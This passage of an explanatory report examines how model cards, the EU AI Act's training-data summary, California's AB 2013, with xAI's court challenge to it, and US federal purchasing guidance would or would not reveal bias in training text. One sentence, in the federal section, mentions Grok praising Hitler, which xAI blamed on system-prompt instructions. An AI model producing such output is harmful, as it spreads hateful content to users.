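Third, a card doesn't impose any rules. Only 106 of the 500 models had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with a model. Even where a policy exists, it may conflict with the licence. About 61% of the models came with permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which was written for software and gives people broad rights to use and change it. Alibaba, for example, has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but neither the cards nor the licences mention it, so a court might not enforce it.

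Chae and colleagues therefore propose three connected documents: a card that covers safety more fully, a standard use policy, and a new licence that makes the policy binding. They also discuss several objections, the best of which is that compulsory disclosure often fails. Legal scholars have argued that privacy notices and similar documents seldom help the people who receive them and can crowd out more useful information.

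Chae and colleagues reply that people who build on open models have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. But the developers who told Tang and colleagues that they disliked long cards were also technically skilled. The objection is therefore stronger than Chae and colleagues acknowledge, although it is mainly an argument for shorter cards with better evidence.

The researchers also accept that companies may report only flattering results, and argue that having to keep three documents consistent would make this harder. This requirement might expose a company whose licence contradicts its card, but it would not reveal a bias test that the company ran and left out. Independent audits, which they also recommend, are more likely to reveal omitted tests.

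For bias, the proposal has its priorities in the wrong order. The new card would put a model's origins ahead of its test results, treat numerical safety tests as optional, and avoid "abstract principles" such as fairness. Knowing a model's origins helps in tracing a problem, but Steed and colleagues' classifier had almost the same bias about jobs without any pretraining. Fairness can also be reported concretely. A company choosing a model to moderate comments would learn more from a short table of false alarms by group than from a complete list of the models used to train it.

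## What must developers disclose about training text by law?

Model cards are voluntary, but the European Union and California require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the US government asks for documents about the language models it buys. All three sets of rules were in force in December 2026.

| Rules | Who must disclose | Who sees it | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
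| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks | The public, but some documents go only to authorities or business customers | August 2025 |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | The public | January 2026 |
| Federal purchasing guidance | Companies that sell language models to US agencies | The agency | December 2025 |

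### Which websites must a European summary name?

Under the current wording of the AI Act, these developers' main duties include publishing a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training (European Commission, *Article 53*). They must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which requires more detail about some sources than others.

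| How the developer got the text | What the summary must include |
|---|---|
| Downloaded a public dataset | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| Scraped websites itself | Names of its crawlers, dates, kinds of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Licensed it from rights holders | Whether it did so, and whether the data was text, images, audio or video |
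| Got a private dataset another way | Name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Collected it from its own users | Whether it did so, and which kinds of service it used |
| Generated it with another model | Name of that model, if it is on the market |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all public data of its type, such as text. Small companies can list fewer domains, the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower.

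The template has no separate section for social media, so whether readers can tell that a model was trained on Reddit posts depends on how the developer got them. A developer that scraped Reddit itself would almost certainly have to list the site, because it contains so much text. One that took the same posts from a Common Crawl snapshot would only have to name Common Crawl, which the template treats as a public dataset. Google and OpenAI, which have agreements with Reddit, might only have to tick a box for licensed text. xAI would describe X as one of its own services.

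The summary also reveals little about how much text a developer used. The developer chooses one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A research model trained on 20 billion tokens and a commercial one trained on 9 trillion would report the same range. The European Commission does not require the exact mix of sources, because it wants to protect trade secrets.

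How much text comes from each source matters a great deal for bias. Suppose two developers scrape the same two large news sites, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. If the first developer takes nine times as much text from the left-leaning site and the second takes equal amounts from each, their lists of domains could still be identical.

Researchers could still use the lists to classify news sites by political leaning, as Ceron and colleagues did, although the lists would let them count only sites, not documents. Hateful text is harder to trace from a list of large domains because it is scattered across many websites. A link to a public dataset is more useful because anyone can download the text and measure it, which is how Waight and colleagues found Chinese state media in CulturaX.

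A developer that used only part of a large public dataset must describe in general terms how it selected that part. It must also describe how it removed illegal content, but it need not describe filters meant to improve the model's abilities. The template does not require the kind of check that Dodge and colleagues ran on C4, which showed that a blocklist removed far more text in some dialects than in others.

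One field covers "demographic specificities" of the training data and could include a direct measurement of skew, such as NVIDIA's comparison of male and female references. But developers have to fill it in only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to describe, so a developer that has never counted such references can leave that comparison out.

### Who sees the documents about bias?

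The AI Act also requires developers to prepare two documents that they don't have to publish. One is technical documentation for national authorities and the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. The other is for companies that want to build the model into their own products.

The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets out what information each reader gets. One field covers any methods the developer used to address "identifiable biases" in the training data, with a recommended length of 200 words. Only the authorities may see this field, and only if the AI Office requests it, and they must keep it confidential. Companies that build on the model get a general description of how the developer cleaned and filtered the data.

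The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the document for these companies, and it doesn't mention bias either. But Article 53 requires that document to give them a good understanding of the model's limitations. A company could argue that a known bias is such a limitation, although the Act does not make this explicit.

This arrangement withholds the information from the people who could use it most. A company about to fine-tune a model needs to know which groups to test, whereas an authority may never request the form. If the authority does request it, the developer must describe its methods for dealing with bias in the data but need not report how well they worked. A developer could answer "We removed pages with a high toxicity score" without disclosing how much harmless text about gay people it also removed.

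Open models are exempt from both documents if they have a free and open-source licence and their developers publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models. All open models under these rules still need a public summary. Users of an exempt model may therefore have no document about bias, though they can download the weights and run their own tests.

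Models released in the EU since August 2, 2025 need a summary from the day they go on the market. Developers of older models have until August 2, 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why they can't recover the information. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On August 24 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

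### What have companies published in California?

California's law applies to more developers but requires less detail. California's *Civil Code section 3111* covers generative AI systems, free or paid, released or substantially modified since January 1, 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no exemption for small companies or open models. The law exempts only systems used solely for security, flying aircraft, or national defence.

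Developers must publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the kinds and number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned the data and why. None of the topics is about who wrote the text, which groups it describes or what opinions it contains.

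An earlier version of the bill would have required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm ECJ Law, legislators changed this to a high-level summary because a developer's choice of datasets might itself be a trade secret. The firm adds that some developers may now claim one summary of all their data is enough.

In its published summary, for example, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, including public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, according to Popular AI. OpenAI also discloses that it began collecting data around 2018. But these categories don't show whether the public material is mostly news or mostly forums, how much of each the company used, or how the data differs between models.

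In 2019, when no law required it to, OpenAI described GPT-2's corpus in more detail than the Californian summary provides. Other people built the open copy that Gehman and colleagues used from that description, whereas the summary's categories are too broad for anyone to rebuild a corpus from them.

xAI's summary also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. A company that publishes too little, or nothing, might face a lawsuit from the state, but AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. A legislative committee expected the state to rely on its general law against unfair competition.

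### Should training data stay secret?

xAI is challenging the law in court. It sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports its claim that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection.

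On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's challenge continues. He treated the summaries the law requires as probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely than other speech. He also found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal's view that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but it needed to show that it was likely to win.

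xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard arguments on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions will remain open whatever the court decides. In the meantime, developers must still publish their summaries.

The case for secrecy is that finding good training data takes time and money. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible for a company that has found an unusual source or a better way of combining ordinary ones.

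California replies that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where their biases and limitations might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the state, adds that large technology companies control what the public knows about systems that affect the information people see. Commentators cited in *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* note that OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries, which suggests that a developer can comply without revealing anything valuable.

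That last argument works only if a vague summary satisfies the law. Publishing such a summary would do xAI little harm, but it would also tell readers little. If California can demand named sources and quantities, readers would learn much more, but xAI would have a stronger trade-secret claim. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

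Secrecy is hardest to justify for the figures that matter most for bias, because a developer could publish the share of hateful pages in its corpus, or the ratio of male to female references, without naming any source. NVIDIA has published a finding of this kind. A figure for political leaning would be harder to require by law. California defends its summaries as factual product information, but whether a document is left-leaning is a matter of judgement, and the labels from Ceron and colleagues' two models often differed from people's.

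### What does the US government ask for?

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means a model should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers should not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements in its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

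The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires every request for bids on a language model to ask for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- model, system "and/or" data cards
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

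Because the list uses "and/or", a company can supply a system card and no document about its data. Vought acknowledges that companies seldom produce all three kinds of card. The guidance describes what cards often contain, such as a summary of training and test scores, but sets no minimum requirements for their contents. An agency that relied on this list alone could receive a long report on cyber risks with nothing about political bias.

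Agencies that think they need more information can request the results and methods of the company's bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. They can also ask about safety filters and the system prompt, which could reveal instructions like those xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler. Finally, they can ask about any changes the company made to comply with another government's rules, so a developer that adjusted its model for the EU or California might have to explain this to a federal buyer.

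None of the listed items covers the political content of the training text. This is a significant gap, because Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 leaned left before any post-training. If a model's leaning came from ordinary web pages, its developers may not have "intentionally encoded" anything, yet the model might still not be neutral. The guidance has no standard test or pass mark for such cases.

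Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) explained the two principles in its purchasing guidance that May. If a company refuses to correct a violation, an agency can end the contract. But Hickok (2026) objects in Lawfare that companies may evaluate their own models and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. The budget office's guidance doesn't cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it there. It expires on December 11, 2027 unless the office extends it.

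### Would these rules reveal a skew?

Each aim requires different facts. An illustrator who suspects that a company copied a drawing needs to know whether the company used a particular website. A single copy may matter, however small its share of the corpus. Someone worried about discrimination needs proportions, such as how often the text links a group with violence, and the model's test results for each group. A buyer who wants a politically neutral model needs to see how it answers political questions, whatever it was trained on.

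The summaries required in Europe and California are best suited to copyright. The European Commission also wants its template to help companies assess the diversity of the data and protect people from discrimination. But the template leaves out the proportions needed to assess diversity. The table compares the rules with what researchers have measured.

| Information | EU public summary | California | Federal purchases |
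|---|---|---|---|
| Main websites or datasets | Many of them | Sources or owners, perhaps only in general terms | Only if on a card |
| Share of hateful text | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Balance of left- and right-leaning text | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Filters' effects on different groups | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Results of political bias tests | Not required | Not required | If the agency asks |
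| False alarms for different groups | Not required | Not required | If the agency asks for bias tests and the company measured them |

None of these rules would directly reveal the skews researchers have measured in training text. The European summary is the most useful of the three because it can lead researchers to a public dataset they can measure themselves. It is less useful for licensed posts and a company's own user data, which outsiders can't download.

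The rules also mostly don't cover classifiers. A company that fine-tunes RoBERTa to detect hate speech probably doesn't have to publish a summary of its training data in Europe or California, because the model does one task and generates no text. The company could sell the classifier to a forum without disclosing who labelled the comments or how often the classifier flags harmless posts about gay people.
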